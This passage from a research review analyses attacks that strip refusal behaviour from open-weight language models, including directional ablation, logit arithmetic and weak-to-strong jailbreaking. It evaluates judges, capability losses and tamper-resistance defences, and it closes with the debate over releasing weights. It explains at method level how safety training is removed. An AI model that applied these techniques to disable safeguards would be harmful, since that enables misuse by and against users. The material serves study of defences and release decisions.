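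Young's own data confirm this. Of eight edited versions published by others, four refused less than the best version Young produced from the same model. For the newer Qwen model, the refusal rate was 1.4 percent in the public version and 14.0 percent in Young's best. For the newer OLMo model, the rates were 0.7 and 10.8 percent. So someone else's edit removed almost all refusals even from the model that most clearly resisted direction-based edits.

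An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the safety training. After the simplest direction-based edit, the newer Gemma model refused 90 percent of requests, slightly more than before. The optimization-based edit reduced its refusals to 0.6 percent, so an auditor who had tried only the simplest method might have wrongly called the model robust.

Chance variation between searches is the larger problem for comparing generations. Young ran each search on the main pairs only once, but repeated the ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed. All ten refusal rates changed, by a median of 9 points and a maximum of 25. Under the optimization-based method, the newer small model kept 14 points more refusal than the older one in the first run, but this gap disappeared in the second.

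Young estimated from these repeats that the refusal rate from a single search has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two independent searches then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, so a gap between generations must exceed about 26 points to stand out clearly. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the main pairs had a gap that large.

That count also depends on how the noise is assumed to vary with the refusal rate. Rates near 0 or 100 percent have less room to vary than rates near 50 percent, and if the noise follows that pattern, only one of the 16 comparisons exceeds it. Ten repeats were too few to show which assumption is better, and noise measured on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters may not apply to larger ones. When Young averaged the direction-based methods within each pair, the OLMo increase was the only difference between generations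 that exceeded the estimated noise under both assumptions.

The optimization-based results are especially uncertain because each comes from a single run per model. Another version of the newer Qwen model, published by someone else and made with the same method and default settings, refused 26 percent of the requests, while Young's version refused 40 percent. Much of that model's apparent resistance depends on the 40 percent figure.

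Young also tested every model with its optional reasoning mode off and took only one response per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token. With reasoning on, the models might refuse more requests or fewer.

### How the judge changes the result

All these rates depend on WildGuard's labels, which no one has checked against human judgments of edited models' responses. *SORRY-Bench (2024)*, a collection of unsafe instructions for testing refusals, compares automated judges' labels with human judgments of whether unedited models fulfilled each request.

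The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If a judge and a person each called half of the responses refusals, they would agree on 50 percent by chance. A kappa of 0.37 would then mean they agreed on about 69 percent of responses, and a kappa of 0.81 on about 90 percent.

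| Judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Perspective API, a toxicity detector | 0.01 |
| MD-Judge, a safety classifier | 0.37 |
| List of refusal keywords | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier | 0.41 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| Language models fine-tuned on human labels | about 0.81 |

The toxicity detector did so badly because a response can fulfill an unsafe request in polite language, for example by giving unqualified medical advice. Llama Guard 2, which Arditi and colleagues used alongside a phrase list, is meant to detect unsafe content, so its low score on a different task does not mean that it detects such content poorly. The fine-tuned judges were trained on labeled responses to each of the benchmark's instructions, which probably makes their score higher than it would be on new instructions.

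Editing a model seems to make keyword lists less reliable. In Young's study, a keyword list and WildGuard agreed fairly well on the original models, with a kappa of 0.73. On the edited models, their agreement fell to about 0.4, while WildGuard and a second language-model judge still agreed at 0.82. Two judges can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right.

Many edited models still use cautious language after they stop refusing, so a keyword list can mistake their answers for refusals. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared a keyword list with a trained classifier on 900 responses that six edited models gave to harmful requests. The keyword list counted 72.2 percent as non-refusals, and the classifier counted 95.7 percent. For an edited Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 50 and 100 percent. Most of the disagreements involved answers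 with disclaimers, which contained words such as "illegal" but still attempted the task.

Removing general safety words from the list brought its rate to 96.8 percent, close to the classifier's, but the match was mostly a coincidence. The published rates imply that the shorter list flagged 29 responses as refusals and the classifier flagged 39, with only 11 flagged by both.

The later study found a similar pattern across models. Young had expected keyword lists to undercount refusals, because models can refuse without using a listed phrase. In the first 100 tokens of each response, the keyword refusal rate was on average within a percentage point of WildGuard's, but for individual models the two differed by an average of 7 points, in both directions. Over the whole response, the keyword rate was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because disclaimers often came late in long answers.

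A response can also avoid refusal phrases without helping, as the deflections in Khindkar and Povarova's study did. Young used HarmBench's classifier to check for harmful content, and it labeled 75 percent of the edited main models' non-refusals as harmful. About two-thirds of the non-refusals across all the edited models were cut off at the study's length limit, so a judge could not tell whether the model would have completed the task.

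### Compliance without competence

A model that complies with a harmful request and genuinely attempts the task may still lack the competence to complete it. Young cites two results to show this, but the findings of the original experiments are more specific than the headline numbers.

*Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) tests whether removing refusal helps with legitimate security work, such as repairing vulnerable code, which aligned models sometimes decline because it resembles misuse. David and Gervais tested three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 30 authorized security tasks. They also used ten misuse requests outside the authorized scope to measure whether unsafe compliance increased.

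| | Security score | Refusals on security tasks | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.46 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.13 |

Removing one refusal direction raised the security score by only 0.04. The unmodified models had refused 17 percent of the security tasks, so refusal could not explain most of their failures. If refused tasks scored zero, the models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted. Attempting another 6 percent of tasks with that average score would add about 0.03, nearly the whole gain. Removing a random direction reduced refusals on these tasks as much as removing the refusal direction did.

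The rise in unsafe compliance was much more specific to the refusal direction, since the random direction had no effect on it. Across ten requests to each of three models, the rate rose from 0.10 to 0.47, or from 3 responses to 14. A response counted if it did not refuse and used the language of step-by-step instructions, so the rate does not measure whether the instructions would have worked. The result for four directions is harder to explain, because removing them left unsafe compliance unchanged. David and Gervais conclude that researchers have to test separately how they build and remove the directions.

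The small gain in the security score is unreliable. In a pilot with 26 prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the scores of the same three models by 0.08 to 0.12. Fine-tuning on security examples raised the score far more than removing refusal did, though part of that gain may come from learning to format answers to fit the scoring rules. On four repair tasks checked by running the code, the pass rate was 25 percent both before and after removing one refusal direction, and 50 percent after fine-tuning.

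*Willing but Unable (2026)* reports a similar separation between willingness and ability in code-writing models that were asked to insert vulnerabilities into programs. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had refused at most 7 percent of these requests to begin with, so removing refusal changed almost nothing. It often understood the instruction but could not make the required change. Among models that no longer refused, success depended on size. Removing refusal let the models use abilities they already had but did not add new ones.

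### Where the 92 percent loss comes from

The other result is a loss of up to 92 percent in accuracy, which Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found after some jailbreaks. They avoided the difficulty of judging harmful answers by making models refuse harmless questions instead. In one setup, for example, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics problems, then used jailbreaks to make it answer and checked the answers against the known solutions. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

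tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after jailbreak) / original accuracy

Only questions the jailbroken model answered count toward its accuracy, so refusals do not affect the tax. The original Llama model solved 93.9 percent of the school mathematics problems. A jailbreak with a 91 percent tax, the highest in that test, would leave it solving about 8 percent of the problems it answers.

The largest losses in accuracy came from an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt until the target complies. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, but the new context could still be distracting. Undoing the refusal training by fine-tuning and filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions both largely preserved accuracy. When the refusals came from an instruction in the system prompt, adding an instruction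 to answer did not measurably reduce accuracy.

The 92 percent loss of accuracy therefore came from certain prompts. The researchers did not test directional ablation or logit arithmetic, neither of which requires rewriting the question. Fine-tuning is the closest comparison because it also changes the model's computation. It reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that a model can keep its abilities when refusal is removed. In a test that used a model's real safety training, the researchers reworded math problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking. Jailbreaks then reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy by up to 26 percent.

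Newer models seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities (2026)* tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using harmless biology questions. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing under nearly all the attacks when given the most time to reason. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The later study covers only one model family, but it weakens any argument that a jailbroken model is safe because it is less competent.

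### Losses in mathematics and coding

Editing the weights can damage abilities unrelated to refusal. The amount of damage varies so much between edits of the same model that removing refusal cannot be the only cause.

Young's 2025 comparison covered four editing tools and 16 models, but measured the change in ability for only three tools and three models. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems each version solved.

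| | Original | Tool with automated search | Simpler tool A | Simpler tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The largest loss, 18.8 points, and the largest gain, 1.5 points, both occurred in Yi-1.5 9B. The gain may be chance, since it is close to the test's standard error of about 1.3 points, but the loss is far too large to be chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, no edited model lost more than about 1.6 points.

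Young suggests that mathematical reasoning may share internal mechanisms with refusal. The two simpler tools barely affected Yi's mathematics, which seems to count against that idea, but they may have preserved mathematics because they removed less refusal. This can't be checked because the study reports refusal rates only for the tool with automated search. Young also ran each edit only once, and the later study showed how much repeated searches can differ.

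That later study measured more models and mostly found small losses. Across 42 edited models, the average change on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Some losses on individual tests were larger, including 13 points on basic programming for one edit of the older OLMo model.

The correction for rescaled layers had the worst side effects. It lowered refusal in the newer Gemma model by a further 20 points, but also lowered the model's score on one coding test by 53 points and its average across all five tests by 21.

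These losses occurred even though the search allowed only a small change in the first token's probabilities. An edit can barely change the start of an answer and still disrupt the reasoning or code that follows. In Young's data, the size of the first-token change had essentially no correlation with lost ability, but models that differed more from the original across the whole response tended to lose more.

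Refusals of harmless requests also fell in 41 of the 42 edited models, which is often a welcome side effect. The exception was the failed edit of the newer Gemma model, which had not reduced refusals of harmful requests either.

### More optimistic forecasts

Ability tests would not detect a change in how a model makes judgment calls. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such a change in a task that involves no harmful requests. Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an edited version of each predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the coming week, using the same analysts' briefs and the same transcript of a debate about the stock. Each model answered five times per week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models.

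Weekly price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models with the same information more likely reflects inclination than skill. The edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95 percent interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The edited models were more optimistic both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. None of the four models showed skill at picking stocks.

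The original models refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so the edit could not have revealed forecasts that they had previously refused to give. General damage to the models is also an unlikely explanation. All four models always gave validly formatted answers. On the other instruction-following checks, the edited Qwen model matched its original, though the edited Gemma model did slightly worse on some.

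Other changes were less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited Gemma model's average stated confidence fell by 0.008 and the edited Qwen model's rose by 0.109. Both edited models wrote longer criticisms of their own decisions and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. The edited Qwen model also chose longer time horizons for its forecasts, picking the shortest option, one week, about 55 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the original.

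The increase in optimism is the most convincing result because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. The data did not confirm a second prediction, that editing would make low confidence rarer. The list of uncertainty words was supposed to be fixed in advance but was not, so the paper treats the findings on wording as exploratory.

Fafuła also had to discard one full set of results and rerun the edited Gemma model with its original chat template. The model had come with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. Anyone who downloads an edited model could run into a similar problem and might wrongly blame it on the removal of refusal.

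The cause of the optimism is still unclear. Both edited models came from the same publisher, whose exact procedure is not public, and the experiment used only one task, in Polish. It also had no control in which an edit of similar size removed something other than refusal. David and Gervais used such a control and found that some apparent effects of removing refusal also follow from removing a random direction. The optimism could therefore come from losing the refusal direction in particular or from disturbing the weights in general, though in either case it matters to someone who uses the edited model to make decisions.

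### Side effects of arithmetic on logits

Both of Young's studies and Fafuła's measured side effects in models with edited weights. David and Gervais intervened on activations, and they list controls applied during decoding, which include logit arithmetic, as outside their scope. None of these side-effect figures can therefore be carried over to a blend of two models' logits.

The attack papers show only roughly how logit methods affect a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues' version of weak-to-strong jailbreaking barely reduced mathematical accuracy, but emulated disalignment often made the generated text worse.

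Lowering λ should change more of a model's behavior than removing a refusal direction does. Some of the changes may be improvements, as with school mathematics in Zhu and colleagues' adjustable Qwen model. A side effect measured at one value of λ may therefore shrink, grow or change sign at another, so a test comparable to Fafuła's would have to repeat the forecasts across the range of values a user might choose.

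## Defences and release decisions

A developer can't control how people run a model after publishing its weights, so any protection must be in place before release. The developer can change how the model learns to refuse, make it harder to fine-tune, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or withhold some of what it would otherwise publish. These choices protect against different kinds of arithmetic because the attacks use different models.

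Directional ablation uses only the aligned model, so a developer can try to train that model to resist it. Emulated disalignment also uses the base model, which safety training leaves unchanged. An attacker who has the base model can always run it alone, whatever the developer does to the aligned model. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the shift in the large model's token probabilities comes from two small models, which the developer may have released years earlier.

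| What the developer changes | Logit arithmetic with a base model | Weak-to-strong jailbreaking | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains refusal to survive ablation | Can't make the attacker worse off than with the base model | Little effect, since the small pair can outweigh a stronger refusal | Reduces success, by very different amounts |
| Trains the model to resist fine-tuning | No effect expected | Could make a small unsafe model harder to produce | Mixed results |
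| Filters the pretraining data | Limits what both models know | Limits what the large model knows | Limits what the model knows |
| Withholds the base model | Removes the best-matched partner | Stops only the version that uses a base model | No effect |
| Withholds token probabilities | Works only for a hosted model | Works only for a hosted model | Not relevant |

Most of the experiments concern the last column. The other entries follow mainly from the formulas.

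### Defenses designed for fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which rehearses the attack during training. At each step, the software simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how harmful the resulting model is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage:

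minimize: a · (harm after a simulated attack) + b · (loss on ordinary text)

The numbers a and b balance safety against usefulness. With one measure of harm, the defence disrupted only the first few steps of the simulated fine-tuning, and the attacker soon recovered. With another, which rewarded uncertainty about dangerous topics, it eventually disrupted every step. The researchers tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of training steps. Their threat model included only attackers who fine-tune.

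A second method, SEAM, trains the model so that the weight changes that would improve harmful answers also make ordinary answers worse. An attacker who fine-tunes the model for harm should then end up with a less capable model.

Both methods work by interfering with further training, which arithmetic doesn't involve. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested how this affects directional ablation by applying it to Llama 3.1 8B with and without each defense, using three collections of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after ablation.

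| | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM made the model safer before the attack but gave little protection once the attack removed the direction. TAR protected the model better but damaged its general ability. The model trained with TAR scored 47 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 68 percent for the undefended model and 63 percent for the one trained with SEAM.

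### Ninety-six tries at each request

Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time, at three strengths, which produced 96 edited versions of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a request as a success if any of the 96 gave a harmful answer, so the rates after ablation don't describe a single edited model.

This scoring suits an attacker willing to try every version and read the results. It also magnifies the effect of the judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless responses, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 96 harmless responses 62 percent of the time. Errors on similar responses are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect should be smaller but could still be substantial.

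Success depended on the number of edits tried and how they were chosen. On BeaverTails, a single edit chosen at random succeeded 4 percent of the time against SEAM and 5 percent against TAR, about the same as with no attack. Using the edit that had worked best on separate requests raised success to 58 percent against SEAM but only 6 percent against TAR. With ten edits chosen this way, the rates were 70 and 15 percent. One well-chosen edit therefore worked on most requests against SEAM, while the 26 percent for TAR combines many edits that each worked on a few requests. Each edit changed a single layer, whereas the original method ablates the direction at every layer, so these results may understate what one full edit could do.

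The TAR figures are inconsistent within the paper. The main results give 62 percent on AdvBench and 33 percent on HarmBench, but the comparison of attack budgets gives 68 and 77 percent for what the paper describes as the same full search. Only the BeaverTails figure, 26 percent, is the same in both. The 33 percent is harder to reconcile with the rest of the data, because five random edits already reached 52 percent on HarmBench. If 77 percent is correct, TAR lowered the success rate on HarmBench by 20 points rather than 64.

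In another test in the same paper, with a different judge and a different sample of BeaverTails requests, ablation succeeded 83 percent of the time against TAR and 99 percent against the undefended model. TAR therefore lowered the success rate by 16 points in this test, compared with 59 in the earlier one, so the 26 percent figure alone gives too favorable a picture of TAR.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered its internal representations at run time. The researchers tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit prevented a badly damaged model from counting as a successful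 attack.

Harm scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on whether a response complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR defense lowered the highest harm score by 0.12, but the defended model answered only 18 percent of the knowledge questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the original. Of this 27-point loss, 8 points came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

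Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defenses on three models. Most had little effect on harm after a full-strength attack. They were more useful against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2 percent harmful. Under this attack, one defense, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. Such defenses may therefore help against accidental damage or a casual attacker, even if they don't stop a determined one.

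TamperBench does not include directional ablation or logit arithmetic among its attacks, but its results still show that any defense against arithmetic has limited value. Someone with the weights can use whichever attack works, and could still fine-tune a model that resisted every form of arithmetic. In preliminary tests, larger models were no safer, and Llama 3 70B reached a harm score of 0.93 after fine-tuning.

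### Training refusal to survive ablation

Other defenses target directional ablation. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, remove the refusal direction during training so the model has to learn to refuse without it. They mainly wanted to protect models against adversarial prompts, which they argue also work by suppressing this direction. According to Young's survey of defenses, the method cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53 to 10 percent.

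Young's survey also covers extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens. With this defence, ablation lowered refusal by at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary models. Another approach plants a decoy signal in the activations, so that the attacker removes the decoy and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. The decoy reduced the success of one automated editing tool from 88.7 to 18 percent.

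Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. During training, ART calculates a refusal direction for every layer and ablates the one whose removal makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the original weights to make those answers less likely in the ablated model. On BeaverTails, this lowered the success rate of ablation against Gemma 3 1B from 93 to 49 percent, but the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests rose from 0 to 11 percent.

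ART protected only against the attack used in its training. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of ablation from 99 to 65 percent but left the rate for fine-tuning unchanged at about 77 percent. Combining ART with TAR lowered both rates, to 67 percent for ablation and 43 percent for fine-tuning.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to spoil the attacker's estimate of the direction. Their training reduces how well the refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, measured by

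separability = (difference between the groups' average components)² / (sum of the groups' variances)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average components along the refusal direction were 7 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones. If each group had a variance of 1, the separability would be 25/2, or 12.5. If training moved the averages to 5 and 4.5, the separability would fall to 0.125 and the two groups would mostly overlap. Removing the direction would then erase little of the difference between them. Other parts of the training objective preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers, so the model has to represent the distinction in some other way.

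On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the harm score after ordinary directional ablation from 0.80 to 0.05. The automated editing tool was a more effective attack, with a score of 0.17, but that was still far below the undefended model's 0.85. Brugere and colleagues compared seven defenses against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their overall score also counted answer quality and the model's remaining knowledge.

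By that score, refusal-feature adversarial training was worse than no defense on five of the eight models. This seems to conflict with the large benefit Young cites, but Brugere and colleagues retrained every defense at its default settings, which may not have suited each model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method barely reduced harm from ablation, and it made the model much more likely to comply when the attacker supplied the opening of a compliant answer. Brugere and colleagues' own defense also had an advantage in that test, because it was the only one trained against such openings.

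Several defences achieved low harm scores by damaging the model. One left Llama 3.2 1B with a harm score of almost zero, but the model also refused 86 percent of harmless requests. A developer who looked only at harmful answers would have ranked this defence above INSEP.

The attacks in the INSEP tests mostly used prompts similar to those in the defense's training data, although the defense also held up when the attacker's prompts came from a separate collection. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who fine-tunes the defended model, or one who searches it for a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models.

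Kuo and colleagues suggest that a robust model needs to distinguish clearly between harmful and harmless requests. After ablation, the two kinds of request remained further apart in the activations of their TAR model than in those of the undefended model. INSEP brings the two groups together by design, but only along the direction an attacker would estimate. Both findings can hold if a model keeps the distinction in a form that a difference in means does not capture.

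### Filtering the pretraining data

Arithmetic cannot reliably produce a dangerous procedure that neither the base model nor the aligned model learned, whatever the value of λ. Filtering the data before pretraining can keep such knowledge out of both models, while training a finished model to forget it leaves it in the original. TAR, for example, can suppress a model's knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons, but if the developer also publishes the original model, a user can recover that knowledge by setting λ to 0.

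Filtering has limits too. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the attacker can fine-tune the small unsafe model on facts that the large model lacks. A user can also paste a document containing those facts into the prompt. Many harms, such as harassment, need no specialized knowledge, so a model trained on ordinary text can still produce them.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in their pretraining. One learned from unfiltered text and another only from text that a classifier had rated safe. The other four combined the filtered text with unsafe text rewritten to explain or warn about the danger. Three of these also included tags marking harmful material, examples of refusals, or both. The researchers ablated a direction in each model and tested each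 model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

Filtering alone did not preserve refusal after ablation. The version with filtered and rewritten text refused the largest number of harmful requests before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterward. Adding tags or refusal examples made refusal more durable, and the version that combined all of these methods changed the least.

These results measure refusal and give little evidence about what the models know. The study would have counted an answer as a failure to refuse even if filtering had left the model unable to give useful instructions. The paper also concludes that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but none of the six versions used refusals alone, and the closest one was fairly robust.

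The attack may have been weak. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted each group's own average from its activations before looking for the main direction of variation. This would remove the difference in means that the original method uses to find the refusal direction. It might explain why a Qwen3 model lost no refusals in this study, whereas the undefended Qwen3 14B had the second-lowest overall score of the eight models that Brugere and colleagues attacked. The evidence that richer pretraining makes refusal more durable is therefore tentative. The stronger argument for filtering is that a model can't reveal what it never learned, and testing that requires measuring what the model knows.

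### Withholding base models and probabilities

A developer can publish the aligned model without its base model. This deprives attackers of the best model to pair with it for emulated disalignment, but Zhou and colleagues also got harmful results from mismatched pairs that shared a vocabulary. An attacker could instead make an unsafe counterpart by fine-tuning a copy of the aligned model, which is how the small unsafe model in weak-to-strong jailbreaking was made.

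Choosing an unusual vocabulary for a model would hinder logit arithmetic but not rule it out. ALIGNBEAM (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) translates between vocabularies by converting one model's likely tokens into text and then into the other model's tokens. Across model families, about 88 percent of these tokens map to a single token in the new vocabulary. Subtracting a translated distribution would probably be less reliable than adding one.

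Withholding a base model also affects legitimate users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found that models made by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21 percent of downloads and those made by further pretraining for 16 percent. Some developers doing this work start from a base model because they want to choose the instruction and safety training themselves. Withholding a base model has little benefit if another with the same vocabulary is already public.

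Several providers now withhold token probabilities. This protects only hosted models, and Zhao and colleagues warn that better ways of extracting logits could weaken that protection.

### Defenses tested against logit manipulation

Rachidy and colleagues tested their deflection training against a forced compliant opening combined with penalties on refusal words. Their training examples pair a safe answer with a harmful one that has the same compliant opening, which teaches the model to give a safe answer even after it appears to have agreed.

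| Attack success on AdvBench | Before training | After deflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 13.1% |

Qi and colleagues' deeper alignment reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 2 only to 59.4 percent. Deflection training barely changed scores on small tests of general ability, but its success depended heavily on the training algorithm. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 on the same data with direct preference optimization, the standard method, the attack still worked 72.6 percent of the time.

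This attack raises and lowers the probabilities of a fixed set of words, while two-model arithmetic compares the models at every token. If the aligned model deflects and the base model doesn't, emulated disalignment will make the deflection less likely, just as it does a refusal. Deflection might protect better against weak-to-strong jailbreaking, since a small safe model that refuses provides no information about how to undo a deflection. But a small model fine-tuned for harm would still favor harmful text, so the remaining protection would have to be tested.

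Of the defences described here, only gradient ascent was tested directly against two-model logit arithmetic, and that attack, weak-to-strong jailbreaking, still succeeded about nine times in ten. The studies by Kuo, Hossain, Brugere and their colleagues did not include this kind of attack, so their results can't establish whether the defences would stop it.

### Using the arithmetic to strengthen refusal

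The same operations can make a model safer, as with the penalty that *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* applies to tokens the base model favors. For each of those tokens, the new logit is

aligned − α · (base − aligned) = (1 + α) · aligned − α · base

This is the blending formula with λ = 1 + α, applied only where the base model would shift the output in the opposite direction. Many of the affected tokens were punctuation and formatting, which suggests that safety training changes much more than a list of dangerous words.

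In ALIGNBEAM, Chawla and colleagues instead blended a small safety-trained model into five others, three of which specialised in medicine, finance or mathematics. The average refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 38.1 to 91.5 percent, while the mathematics model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by only 0.4 points. Because the method blends only the first few tokens, it was much less effective on a set of requests that disguise the harm in a longer story, where refusals rose only from 19.5 to 21.0 percent.

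The method also increased refusals of harmless requests. With a Llama 3.1 8B base model, the refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking questions rose from 11.0 to 22.3 percent. The default version, which generates three candidate answers and chooses the safest, took about five times as long to run as the original model. A version with one candidate took about twice as long.

These methods protect a model only while its operator keeps them running. A hospital that hosts a medical model for its staff can blend every output with that of a safer model, and the staff cannot turn this off. But someone who downloads the medical model can leave out the safer model or set its mixing weight to zero.

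A developer can avoid needing a companion model at run time by training one model to imitate the safer blend. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* does this with a teacher at λ = 1.2. However, the resulting model's safety is again part of its weights, which a user can edit, fine-tune or combine with another model.

### How common modified models are

People have already published thousands of models with their refusals removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus 8,164 copies that other users had compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers. The originals include models changed by fine-tuning as well as by ablation. Both totals are estimates of activity, not exact counts of distinct models, because the paper used a language model to sort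 the search results and counted pages on the site.

Automation made production much faster. People published about 89 original modified models a month before November 2025, when the release of a new tool reduced the process to one command, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Copies make these models hard to withdraw, since deleting the original leaves versions under other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the copies.

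An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7 percent. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. Downloads were unevenly distributed. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least 14 percent of the total. Downloads also include repeated and automated requests, so they don't show how many people used these models.

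They also don't show what people used the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 25 percent as explicitly malicious. This category covered hacking, fraud and content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses. General chatbots made up 37 percent of all the projects, and document-processing tools another 16 percent.

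These counts can't measure how often people use logit arithmetic. Unlike a permanent edit, it doesn't produce a new model file that someone could share. It needs only two ordinary models and some software on the user's computer. Downloads of Llama 2 and its chat version look the same whether the user plans to compare the models, improve one or subtract one from the other.

### The dispute over open release

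Zhou and colleagues concluded from their work on emulated disalignment that developers should reconsider open access to language models, even those with safety training. The case for this has since become stronger, because Hossain and colleagues found no model that withstood all their attacks. Developers also can't recall released weights if someone finds a new attack later.

Weak safeguards also matter more as models become more capable. Hossain and colleagues note that the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed models, which leading companies have warned may be approaching dangerous thresholds. If so, a safeguard that fails on a 7-billion-parameter model today may soon be the only safeguard on a much more capable one. Tamirisa and colleagues add that US tort law requires companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a company that releases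 a model with easily removed safeguards might be liable for the resulting harm.

Supporters of open weights point to benefits that a hosted service can't fully provide. A clinic or law firm can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. A developer can adapt a model to a specialized task or a language the original company neglects. Users can lower their costs and keep access if a provider changes or withdraws its service. The download figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* suggest that customization is a large part of how people use these models.

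Open weights also benefit safety research. Arditi and colleagues needed access to activations to find the refusal direction, and the defences in this section depend on being able to retrain and attack models. Providers could give selected researchers similar access to closed models, but would then decide who gets it and which questions those researchers may study. Open weights let outside researchers check a company's safety claims without its permission.

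A third argument is that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. On this view, emulated disalignment should be compared with a base model given malicious instructions, which was about as harmful once its prompt included five harmful examples. Thousands of uncensored models are already available, so withholding one more ordinary chat model would probably prevent little harm.

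This argument is much weaker for a model that is clearly more capable than any already available. Earlier uncensored models can't provide abilities they lack, so their existence is little evidence of how much risk the new model adds. Each released model also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a series of releases could add up to a large increase in risk even if each step looked small.

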